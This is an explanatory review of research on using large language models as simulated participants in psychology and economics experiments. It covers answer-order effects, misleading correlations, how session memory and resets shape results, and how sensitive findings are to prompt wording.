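The planned tests could not be run on the other six studies because GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a key question in nearly all runs. Park and colleagues called such an answer "correct" if it appeared in at least 99% of runs, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Nine answers met this threshold. Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the options and ran each question again.

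| Question | People in *Many Labs 2* | Simulated, original order | Simulated, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own politics | 38% liberal, 39% moderate, 23% conservative | 99.6% conservative | 99.3% liberal |
| Film star's kiss over $50, both certain | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| The same choice, each with a 1% chance | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five is permissible | 17% | 0% | 0.7% |
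| Would sign a release for a TV commercial | 54% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Would travel to save on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel to save the same sum on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | 99.8% |
| A harmful side effect deserves the most blame | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| A helpful side effect deserves the most praise | under 3% | 99.2% | 3.5% |

Six of the nine answers survived the reversal by the looser test, meaning that at least 90% of runs still gave them. The answer to the politics question did not. That question offered seven options from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", and 1,026 of 1,030 runs chose "strongly conservative", the last option. When the order was reversed, 1,023 of 1,030 runs chose "strongly liberal", which was then last. Together, these results show that the answer depended on the option's position in the list, though either result alone would look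 like a clear finding about the model's politics. Order also affects people's answers, but seldom nearly this much.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model favoured the last option on long scales and the first when there were only two options. This fits the question about a 1% chance of a kiss, where the model chose the kiss every time when it was listed first and 54% of the time when it was listed second. It doesn't fit the question about a harmful side effect, where the model assigned the most blame to the harmful side effect in either order.

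The last two rows of the table come from a study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman's decision has a side effect. People blame him heavily for a harmful side effect and give him little credit for a helpful one. In the human rerun, average blame was 6.03 out of 7 and average praise was 2.54. In the simulation with the original order, the averages were 7.00 and 6.96, so there was almost no asymmetry. With the order reversed, they were 6.63 and 1.22, a larger asymmetry than the human one. A researcher who ran only one version would therefore report a failed or successful replication of this pattern depending on the order used.

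The political labels seem to mean even less in the answers to the 15 moral questions, which ask how much five concerns matter in judging right and wrong: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Liberals tend to rate the first two well above the rest, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly. On authority, the "liberal" runs averaged 3.36 and the "conservative" runs 3.34, compared with 1.88 for human liberals and 2.81 for human conservatives. On all three distance measures the researchers tried, even the "liberal" runs were closer to human conservatives than to human liberals. The researchers describe this as a right-leaning bias, but they also note that the model rated all five concerns highly, including the two that liberals care about most. Any respondent who does this will score close to the conservatives on this survey, regardless of political views.

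Two reviewers suggested that the answers were uniform because the prompts described nobody in particular. The researchers tested this by telling the model to respond as, for example, a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. They drew gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education at random, producing 384 different combinations across 982 runs. The model still answered in every run that pushing the man was impermissible. If its answers had split as people's did, it would have answered "permissible" in about 167 runs. The test covered only this question, the one of the nine on which people were least divided, so it doesn't show whether such descriptions would have varied the answers about politics or money.

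### One model, one prompt and a small denominator

The difference between 37.5% and 50% is one study out of eight. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9% to 76%, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

Leaving out the six uniform studies also makes the model look better, because *Many Labs 2* had replicated the original effect in five of them. Across all 14 studies, people reproduced nine original findings and the simulation reproduced three, which is a more telling comparison than the four against three that remains without those six. The simulation arguably reproduced a fourth finding, in the dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. In that study, 36% of runs accepted diverting a runaway trolley and none accepted pushing the man, which is the human pattern, though Park and colleagues could not calculate the statistic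 they had planned.

Each study also used a single prompt, apart from the reversals, so different wording might have made some effects appear and others disappear. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, list five papers that reported close agreement between people and GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and also tried only one prompt each. Their own experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either keeps a sum of money or gives the other player double. The simulated participants played for 100, 200 and 400 yen, in varying order. In the human study, cooperation fell as the stakes rose. With gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, cooperation was highest in the first game in the prompt and lowest in the last, regardless of the stakes. Averaged over all the stakes, the cooperation rates of gpt-3.5-turbo and Gemini were about the same as the human rate for the smallest stake,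 so a researcher who had not varied the order could have mistaken the order effect for human behaviour.

Uniform answers also appear in models more recent than text-davinci-003, so they are not a quirk of that model, though they do depend on the question. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 because its answers varied so little at 1. When asked whether Knobe's chairman had acted intentionally, three of the four models answered yes on every run if he did harm and no on every run if he did good. Uniform answers also appeared in studies too recent for the models' training data to include much about them. The narrowing was weaker in Gemini Pro, and in a study about consent GPT-4's answers varied more than people's did.

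### A correlation of 0.95 on moral judgments

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known report of close agreement, used the same model, text-davinci-003. The researchers collected 464 short moral scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car, from five published papers. They showed the model another 16 scenarios with human ratings, then had it rate the 464. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 when they compared the model with men, women and different age groups separately.

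The correlation between human averages x and model ratings y, over all scenarios i, is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the overall averages. Nothing in this formula depends on how much people disagree about a scenario, since each scenario enters only through its average. Adding a constant to every model rating, or stretching them all by the same factor, also leaves r unchanged. Suppose people on average rate four acts −3, −1, 1 and 3, and every run of a model rates them −2, 0, 2 and 4. Then r is exactly 1, although each rating is a full point too generous and the simulated participants never disagree.

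A correlation of 0.95 also allows larger errors than it seems to. A straight-line fit from the model's ratings to the human averages leaves errors with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, times that of the averages. If the averages have a standard deviation of two points on the scale from −4 to 4, the typical error is about 0.6 points. By comparison, calling people "consumers" shifted trust by 0.18 points on a scale of similar length. A model can rank murder, theft and kindness almost perfectly and still get the effect of a small change within one scenario wrong, and most psychology experiments measure such small changes.

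Matthew Grizzard's team compared the moral judgments of text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with those of 940 people on 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The ratings correlated highly, but in 52 of the 60 situations they differed clearly from the human averages, with good acts rated too high and bad acts too low. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Almeida and colleagues also found high correlations alongside large differences in a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a risky act more harshly after it has turned out badly. For three of their models, the average answers in each condition correlated with the human averages at 0.71 to 0.84. These models' effects had d values between 1.43 and 5.97, while the largest human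 effect was 0.83.

The choice of scenarios can also push up a correlation. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) gave 30 of the same scenarios to a new sample of people and to gpt-3.5-turbo, and found a correlation of 0.97. But people rated all 30 as clearly good (2.4 or higher) or clearly bad (−1.96 or lower). Using the averages in their item table, a program that gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would have reached 0.99. The full set of 464 scenarios contained milder cases and was a harder test, but the example shows that a model can score well just by separating good acts from bad ones when the scenarios are mostly extreme.

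Schröder and colleagues then altered a few words in each scenario to change its meaning. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Over the 30 altered scenarios, the correlation between gpt-3.5-turbo and people fell to 0.46. Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human answers from 160 psychology experiments, reached 0.61, but the general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.64.

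Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote" and warned that "any given LLM can act as only a single participant", because a model tends to reduce the variety of human judgments to the most common one. Park and colleagues ran the same model a thousand times per study, and on nine questions its answers were nearly identical across runs.

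## Sessions, memory and resets

Park and colleagues could fit each of their surveys into a single prompt, and every run started afresh from that prompt. In many other experiments, participants see something, do something else, and only then answer the questions that matter. Anyone adapting such an experiment has to decide what to include in the model's prompt at each stage.

A session is the text available to a model when it answers, and a session reset starts a new, empty one. If a researcher runs a hundred simulated participants in the same chat, the answers from the second participant on may shift towards those of earlier participants. Resetting the chat between participants prevents this. But if the researcher also resets it between stages of the experiment, the session no longer contains the treatment, so the treatment can't affect the answers to the final questions.

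### How earlier answers leak into later ones

Earlier answers in a conversation can strongly influence later ones. *CAPE* (2025) describes a test with a 120-item personality questionnaire, in which the models chose option (c) only two or three times. When the researchers falsified the conversation history so that the earlier answers read (c), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose (c) 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. The temperature was 0, so the shift did not come from random sampling.

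*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) describes related "carryover effects", in which a model that has invented a fact, refused a request or flattered the user becomes more likely to do so again in the same conversation. The effect was weaker when successive questions were largely unrelated. This is a problem for psychology studies, because questionnaires usually ask many similar questions in a row.

Some carry-over is desirable, because a real person's answers are coherent. Griffin and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave GPT-3 a questionnaire about human values. When the model had access to its previous answers, the relationships between its answers became more like those in people, although the answers themselves were more extreme than people's. A reset after every question would have removed that coherence along with the unwanted carry-over.

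Researchers can also keep the session but control its contents. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) compares two ways of giving a Korean survey to models that had descriptions of real participants. In one, each model's own answers accumulated in the session. In the other, the researchers replaced them with the real participant's answers from the second question onward, so that an early mistake could not distort later answers. The second method works only if the participant has already answered the questions.

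### An experiment that needs a memory

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before. Experiments on it need two phases. In the exposure phase, people attend to some statements, for example by rating their interest. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones.

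Griffin and colleagues wanted to run this experiment on people and on text-davinci-003. They wrote about 200 statements and kept 100, including "London is closer to New York than to Rome" and "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs". They then needed a way to carry exposure to the statements over to the test, and rejected three schemes before settling on a fourth.

The simplest scheme was to send the exposure phase and the test phase as separate requests. This could not produce the effect, because nothing carries over from one request to the next.

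They also considered fine-tuning the model on the statements, so that the exposure would change its weights. They thought this was closer to learning facts at school than to the usual experiment. It would also have complicated the design, since each simulated participant had to see a different set of statements and would have needed a separately trained model.

A third option was to keep the exposure phase in the session and add the test at the end. Griffin and colleagues called this "a fine approach" but found that the model rated long lists reliably only if it repeated each statement beside its rating. Each statement would then appear twice, so human participants would also have to see it twice, and the longer prompt would leave room for fewer statements.

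In this scheme, the program collects the exposure ratings, then builds a new prompt that restates them before requesting the test ratings. For instance, the prompt includes a statement that the model earlier rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as 2, quite uninteresting.

Each simulated participant gave 32 exposure ratings and 32 test ratings. Half the test statements were new and half came from the exposure phase. Participants rated statements on four six-point scales, for truth, interest, sentiment (sad to cheerful) and importance. The 16 repeated statements covered every pairing of exposure scale and test scale once. A balanced scheme varied the statements and their order across participants. The 1,000 runs cost about $200. A thousand people in the UK then rated the same sequences of statements on the survey platform Prolific, taking about ten minutes each.

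Griffin and colleagues summarised the effect of exposure with a straight line. If r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ its average after exposure, then

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

where 3.5 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the boost for a statement at the midpoint, and a negative tilt means that statements which already seemed true gain less. For truth ratings after exposure on one of the other scales, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in the model, with tilts of −0.15 and −0.18. A dubious statement rated 2 when new therefore rises to about 2.5 in people and 2.8 in the model, while one rated 5 stays at about 5.0 in people and rises to 5.3 in the model.

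The simulated boost was twice the human one, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.12 to 0.39 for people, 0.22 to 0.95 for the model). Neither group showed a boost on the other three scales. Rating a statement's truth in the exposure phase removed the effect in both groups, as earlier studies of people had found.

The agreement is weaker at the level of single statements. Text-davinci-003 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the top of the scale, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more from statement to statement in the model, and Griffin and colleagues say they can't be fully confident that it would hold for a list of statements written by someone else. On sentiment and importance, the model's tilts were −0.19, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, while the human intervals include zero. Repetition therefore seems to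 have pulled the model's extreme ratings towards the middle on these scales, even though the offset was close to zero.

*Large Language Models respond to Influence like Humans* (2023), a workshop paper, also reports this experiment and the one on populist news described below. The two papers report the same data and should count as one piece of evidence.

### Is a restated exposure the same as a remembered one?

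The human participants saw a statement on a screen and saw it again a few minutes later, with no list of their earlier ratings. For the simulated participants, the test prompt included the full list of statements they had seen and the ratings they had given, so they did not have to rely on memory as the human participants did.

The illusory truth effect in people is usually attributed to fluency. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth, whether or not they recall having seen it. In people, the effect weakens as the interval between exposures grows, but an exposure restated in the prompt can't fade. A researcher could write "three weeks ago" in the prompt, but that would only test how the model continues text containing those words.

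The restated ratings may also affect the model's answers. If a prompt records that the participant found a claim very important, the model may rate it as truer for that reason and not because of the repetition. When the exposure and test used the same scale, the model could also copy the earlier number. Copying would produce the same zero boost that Griffin and colleagues found after truth ratings, where people probably show no boost for a different reason. Repeating the experiment with the ratings left out of the recap could help check this.

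A language model, however, has no short-term memory apart from its prompt. Even in an ordinary chat, the software resends the earlier messages with each new one, so anything from earlier in the session reaches the model again only as restated text. Researchers can only choose whether to keep the original text or summarize it.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the same 100 statements unchanged, with permission, on four newer and mostly small models. Each model played a social media user and reacted to five news feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. Then, without a reset, it rated that statement and three new ones. The table gives the change in average rating for repeated statements, with the offsets from Griffin and colleagues for comparison.

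| | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.26 | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| text-davinci-003 | +0.54 | 0.00 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The newer models used a seven-point scale and were shown the statement five times, so the effect sizes in the upper and lower rows are only roughly comparable. But the patterns across the columns are very different. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every measure, most of all importance. GPT-5-nano, the only OpenAI model of the four, showed no truth effect. Bouleimen and colleagues consider Gemma the closest to people because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. But Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings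 also rose by more than half a point, while neither rose among Griffin's participants.

The clean result from text-davinci-003 therefore does not hold for language models in general. It is unclear whether the result came from that model or from the restated ratings, since the later study changed both.

### The populist news study

The second experiment by Griffin and colleagues avoided the memory problem because the treatment and the questions fitted naturally on the same page. It recreated a 2017 study in which 7,286 people in 15 countries read one of four versions of a news article about a coming fall in purchasing power. One version was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants, or both. People then rated how much they agreed with the article (persuasion) and how willing they were to act on it, for example by sharing it (mobilisation).

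The prompt looked like a nearly completed survey. The program filled in the participant's country, age, gender, education and politics, along with three answers measuring relative deprivation, the feeling of being worse off than one deserves. It then added the article and one question, leaving only the final number for the model to supply. The program asked each participant's five questions in separate copies of the prompt, so no answer could influence another. Griffin and colleagues had planned to match the human sample but reached their monthly spending limit after 2,153 participants.

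| | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, average (standard deviation) | 5.11 (1.37) | 5.28 (0.72) |
| Mobilisation, average (standard deviation) | 3.81 (1.76) | 5.74 (0.82) |
| Effect of blaming politicians on persuasion | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Effect of blaming immigrants on persuasion | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Effect of blaming immigrants on mobilisation | −0.24 | −1.09 |

The human study tested the hypothesis that blaming immigrants would make the article more persuasive and more mobilising, but found the opposite. text-davinci-003 reproduced this result. That is better evidence than reproducing an expected result, because a model that merely followed the theory would have got it wrong. However, the human study was published in 2020, before the model's training cut-off, so the training text may have included the paper.

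The simulated effects are much too large. Blaming immigrants lowered persuasion by 0.09 standard deviations in people and by 1.29 in the simulation, roughly 15 times as much. The raw effect was about 7.9 times as large in the simulation, and the remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the narrower spread of the simulated answers. The simulated participants were also nearly two points more willing to act than people.

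Simulated participants with higher relative deprivation gave higher ratings on both measures, as people did, though the relationship was about half as strong. The simulation did not reproduce the interaction between deprivation and framing. In people, each extra point of deprivation raised the effect of the anti-immigrant version on mobilisation by 0.086, so the negative effect of −0.24 roughly disappeared for someone three points above average. In the simulation, the interaction was −0.025 and not significant. The smaller sample is unlikely to be the cause, since the simulated answers also varied less, which made up for it.

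A more plausible explanation is that the program drew each simulated participant's traits separately, so deprivation was unrelated to politics or education, whereas in real people they are probably related. The prompts were also all in English, while the human participants had read the article in their own languages.

### One prompt or a running dialogue

*QSTN* (2025), which describes a software tool for questionnaires, names three ways to present several questions to a participant. A battery puts all the questions in one prompt. The sequential format asks them one at a time in the same conversation. The single-item format asks each question in a new session.

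*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reviews 12 published studies that ran economic or psychological tasks on language models. Eight asked each simulated participant only one question, three used the sequential format, and one, a test of GPT-3.5-Turbo, used a battery. Published work followed no common rule, and readers had little way of knowing whether the choice of format mattered.

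The paper then tests this on 25 budget decisions. In each decision, the model divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into money at different rates. In one version, chance decides which account pays out. In the other, one account belongs to another person. The score is the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how consistent the 25 choices are. A score of 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain them all, and a score of 0.8 means that the budgets would have to shrink by 20% to remove the contradictions. Each figure below is an average of 100 sessions.

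| Model | Risk: sequential | Risk: battery | Sharing: sequential | Sharing: battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

The two small models became much less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one reply, and they also did worse with multiple-choice options. GPT-4o and DeepSeek barely changed, although their tiny gains in the sharing task were statistically significant. People average between 0.86 and 0.98 on comparable tasks. Llama scores about as high as people when it makes the decisions one at a time but below that range when it makes them all in one reply, so someone who tested it only the second way might conclude that it is less rational than people.

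The paper recommends the sequential format because it is closer to what people do in a laboratory. That seems reasonable, but the test doesn't show the effect of memory. Neither format resets the session between decisions, and even in a battery the model writes its answers in order, with the earlier ones still in its context. The comparison therefore shows only the effect of presenting the decisions together or one at a time. The test also didn't include GPT-3.5.

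*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a battery needs only one request per participant for each questionnaire, but the model may overlook part of a long prompt or give each item less attention. Asking every item separately avoids this problem but multiplies the number of requests.

The sequential format can be the most expensive of the three, because each request includes everything before it. If a question and its answer take 100 tokens, asking 25 questions in separate sessions uses 2,500 tokens. Asking them in one dialogue uses 100 tokens for the first question, 200 for the second and 2,500 for the last, or 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 32,500 in total. OpenAI's newer interface can store the dialogue for the researcher, but OpenAI still charges for the earlier tokens with each request.

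### How many observations one session contains

Statistical tests usually assume that observations are independent, meaning that one answer tells you nothing about the error in another. Answers from one session break this assumption because they share the same earlier text. If m answers come from each session and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the m answers carry as much information about an average as

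m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Bouleimen and colleagues found that the particular set of surrounding posts explained about 25% of the variation in their ratings, as much as the statement being rated (24%). Taking 0.25 as an illustrative value of ρ, 25 decisions from one session are worth 25 / 7, or about 3.6 independent decisions. A hundred such sessions produce 2,500 decisions but only about 357 independent ones. A test that treated all 2,500 as independent would make the standard error about 2.6 times too small, and many chance differences would look significant.

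Correlation between ratings from the same session can be an advantage when comparing ratings within a session. Suppose each participant rates one repeated and one new statement. Whatever the session adds to both ratings cancels out in their difference. The variance of that difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of a single rating and ρ is the correlation between the two ratings. If ρ is 0.25, the variance is 1.5σ², compared with 2σ² for ratings from separate sessions.

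The studies handled dependence between responses in different ways. The budget experiment turned each session's 25 decisions into one score, so 100 sessions gave 100 observations. Griffin and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling whole participants and whole statements 10,000 times. *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)* (2025) presented each of 30 short exchanges to four models in four versions, then grouped the resulting 480 trials by exchange for analysis because the versions were copies of the same material.

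Starting each run in a new session keeps the runs from influencing one another, but the repeats may still add little information. Bouleimen and colleagues ran every version of their experiment three times from an empty session, and the ratings were practically identical, even at a temperature of 1. Running one prompt in a thousand new sessions shows how one model responds to that prompt. Varying the statements and their order, as Griffin and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the result would hold elsewhere. Asking a model to write many respondents' answers in one reply is worse than repeating a prompt in new sessions, because it puts all the answers in one session.

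### What a new chat carries over

Each API request starts a new session by default. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text request as "independent and stateless". But a program can now carry over earlier messages without resending them, by giving the identifier of a previous response or attaching the request to a stored conversation. If a researcher reuses one of these identifiers for the next participant, the earlier messages carry over and the session is not reset.

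ChatGPT's web page has changed much more. When researchers ran the early GPT-3.5 studies, a new chat carried nothing over from earlier ones. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, describes the changes since then. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving details that users asked it to remember. In April 2025, it began drawing on past chats in general, and the 2026 system builds its picture of the user in the background. OpenAI's stated aim is for new conversations to start "from shared context rather than from scratch", but experimenters need them to start from scratch.

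According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a new chat may draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. If a psychologist discusses a hypothesis with ChatGPT on Monday and pastes the instruction script into a new chat on Tuesday, the simulated participant may have access to the hypothesis. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant, so this leak may affect some runs and not others. The transcript would not necessarily reveal it, and *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply.

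Only unpersonalized temporary chats leave out memory, standing instructions and plugins. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can choose between Personalized and Unpersonalized only before sending the first message. Unpersonalized is the default, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the change. OpenAI's original 2024 announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, said that temporary chats "won't use memory", but this no longer applies to personalized ones. Even in unpersonalized chats, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Putting all the runs in one ChatGPT project with project-only memory would not keep them separate, because chats in the same project can refer to one another.

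The API is the safer choice for a study of any size. Researchers who have to use the web page should start a new, unpersonalized temporary chat for each participant and record that setting with the date.

### Matching the session to the design

The right rule for resetting sessions depends on what each human participant saw. Each person sees one condition in a between-subject design and all conditions in a within-subject design. In a repeated game, players make the same kind of choice several times and learn the result after each round.

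| Design | When to reset | What the session should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Between-subject | Before each participant | That participant's condition and answers |
| Within-subject | Before each participant | All conditions, in an order that varies between participants |
| Repeated game | Before each new game | Every earlier round, with its result |

Between-subject experiments are the easiest to adapt, but researchers still have to decide what the simulated participant should know. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) argues that a simulated participant who sees only one condition may misread the task, and proposes describing both conditions to every participant. However, human participants usually don't have this information, and it may suggest to the model which difference the researcher hopes to find. Studies that describe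 both conditions should therefore also report results without the added description.

Resetting the session between conditions of a within-subject experiment would turn one participant into several. The averages might still be right, but the experiment could not show how one person's answers relate to each other, and the fair human comparison would then be a between-subject study. Keeping the session open allows the order effects that Polachek and colleagues found in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation depended on a game's position in the prompt rather than on the stakes. Varying the order doesn't remove such an effect, but it keeps it from being mistaken for an effect of the conditions. Experiments with a delay between treatment and test, such as those on illusory truth, need the original exposure to be either kept or restated in the session, and neither can reproduce forgetting.

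A repeated game cannot be run as a battery, because the result of each round depends on choices the model has not yet made. When two simulated players face each other, each needs a separate session that contains only what that player would know. GPT-3.5 could also hold only a limited record of the game. At 100 tokens a round, 40 rounds filled the 4,000 tokens that text-davinci-003 could take. In longer games, the researcher had to drop the early rounds or summarize them, and the player again worked from a restated history.

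## What happens when the instructions are reworded

After deciding what text to include in the session, the researcher still has to choose its exact words. A person taking part in an experiment hardly notices whether the instructions begin "You have been recruited" or "You are participating", but notices at once if a story about rescuing a kitten from a tree becomes one about rescuing a tree from a kitten. Rewording the instructions therefore allows two tests of a simulated participant. Its answers should stay the same when the new wording keeps the meaning, and should shift in the same direction and by about as much as people's answers when the new wording changes it.

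Psychologists already check whether two equivalent versions of a questionnaire give the same scores, an agreement called parallel-forms reliability. Lin (2027) applies this idea to language models in the review article *From Prompts to Constructs*. A measure's correlation with any outside quantity cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the correlation cannot exceed 0.63, however strong the underlying relationship. Established questionnaires for people have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90.

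### One instruction, three adaptations

Take a short instruction, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma that Polachek and colleagues gave to their models:

> You and another participant, whom you will never meet, each have 200 yen. You can keep yours or give it away. If you give it away, the other person receives 400 yen. The other person is making the same choice right now. We will pay you whatever you end up with. What do you do?

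If both players give, each ends up with 400 yen, and if both keep, each has 200. A player who keeps the money while the other gives gets 600, and the giver gets nothing. Three prompts that preserve all of this are:

- "Imagine that you and another participant, whom you will never meet, each have 200 yen." The rules follow unchanged, then: "Imagine that we will pay you whatever you end up with. Reply with one letter: A to keep the money, B to give it away."
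- "Ms. Sato and another participant, whom she would never meet, each had 200 yen to keep or give away. Money given away doubled, so the other person received 400 yen. The two chose at the same moment, and the researchers paid them whatever they ended up with. Choosing between keeping and giving, Ms. Sato decided to"
- "You are taking part in a study of decision-making that pays people whatever they end up with." The rules follow unchanged, then: "What do you do, and why?"

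A prompt that says "you" stays closest to the script, but a chatbot may take "you" to mean itself. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* quotes a reply from an earlier study in which the model said that, as an AI language model, it could not take part in surveys or accept tokens as payment. The story about Ms. Sato avoids this by leaving a sentence for the model to finish, as Aher and colleagues did. But it adds a title, "Ms.", and titles alone strongly affected the answers in their ultimatum game. It also asks what somebody else would do, which people answer differently from a question about themselves. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 1993 study of this difference for models in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. In the original study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than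 they were themselves, by 1.71 points.

The third prompt mentions a study, as the prompts of Polachek and colleagues do. Naming the Prisoner's Dilemma would reveal more, because the model has probably read how people behave in it. The same problem arose in Bose's conformity tests. Human participants rarely learn the name of the experiment they are in, so a faithful adaptation leaves it out.

Nobody can pay a language model, so the sentence about payment in the human instructions has no literal equivalent in a prompt. Of the 12 published studies that *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reviews, six left incentives out, four described hypothetical ones, and two did so only for some tasks. In the paper's own budget task, hypothetical payment made no substantial difference to how consistent the models' choices were. The paper recommends describing payment as the human experiment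 did, but its evidence is about consistency and does little to show whether a model gives away more when the money is supposed to be real.

A one-letter answer is easy to score, but the model may favor one letter regardless of what it stands for. Suppose a share p of the runs would keep the money without this effect, and labeling an option A adds b to its share. Then p + b of the runs keep the money when A means keeping, and p − b when A means giving. If the two versions give 70% and 50%, the average of 60% estimates p and half the difference, 10 points, estimates b. This works only if the label's effect is modest. In the politics question that Park and colleagues reversed, the position of the options decided almost every answer, so averaging the two versions would not give a meaningful estimate. An open question removes the labels, but someone has to classify the replies, and asking for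 reasons may change the choice.

### Wordings with the same meaning

Polachek and colleagues compared two versions of their game. One describes the two actions as sending or keeping the money, and the other calls them Strategy A and Strategy B and lists the four possible outcomes. Both have the same payoffs and end with the same request for a letter. The table shows the share of runs in which the model cooperated, with the send-or-keep wording before the arrow.

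| Stake | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 53% → 49% | 8% → 0% | 57% → 56% |
| 200 yen | 60% → 58% | 9% → 0% | 60% → 58% |
| 400 yen | 64% → 47% | 7% → 0% | 65% → 60% |

For gpt-3.5-turbo at 200 yen, the paper reports 79.8% under the second wording, but its counts, 217 of 372 runs, give the 58% shown here. If the counts are right, the two wordings agree to within four points at the smaller stakes and differ by 17 at the largest. That difference is enough to change the finding, because cooperation rises steadily with the stake under one wording but rises and then falls under the other. In people, cooperation fell as the stake rose.

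The new wording removed all variation in GPT-4's decisions. GPT-4 cooperated in 95 of 1,157 valid runs under the first version and in none of 1,189 under the second. Polachek and colleagues call this effect minor, and it is small in percentage points, but a researcher who used only the second version would have reported another case of the "correct answer" effect.

Two benchmarks (fixed sets of tests for comparing models) have measured the effect of paraphrasing over more experiments. REFLEX, from *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), contains 30 classic experiments, nearly all on groups. Simulated participants interact over several rounds, with and without the factor under study, such as the chance to punish people who contribute nothing to a common pot. The net directional score is the share of results in which the simulated effect has the same direction as the human one, minus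 the share in which it has the opposite direction. A score of 1 means every simulated effect matches the human direction, and random guessing would score about 0.

Zheng and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of the instruction that sets the participants' role, left the experiments themselves untouched, and ran everything on one model, GLM-5.3. They give scores for the worst and the best paraphrase:

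| Wording of the role instruction | Experiments with the right direction | Experiments with the opposite direction | Net directional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 of 30 | 6.2 of 30 | 0.453 |
| Worst paraphrase | 16.2 of 30 | 9.6 of 30 | 0.220 |
| Best paraphrase | 22.2 of 30 | 4.4 of 30 | 0.593 |

The counts are averages over five samples of participants. The best and worst paraphrases differ by 0.373, more than the best and worst of the eight models in the benchmark (0.313). If a researcher compares two models with one prompt each, any difference could therefore come from the prompts.

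Part of the gap is due to chance. Zheng and colleagues also tested adding neutral background information, which should have no effect, and the confidence interval for its effect runs from −0.180 to 0.147. This implies chance variation of roughly 0.06 in a single score, so five equivalent wordings would typically span about 0.14 from worst to best. The observed span is more than twice that. The score also exaggerates small changes, because a near-zero effect counts fully as right or reversed depending on its sign. A paraphrase that shifts several weak effects across zero can therefore change the score a lot.

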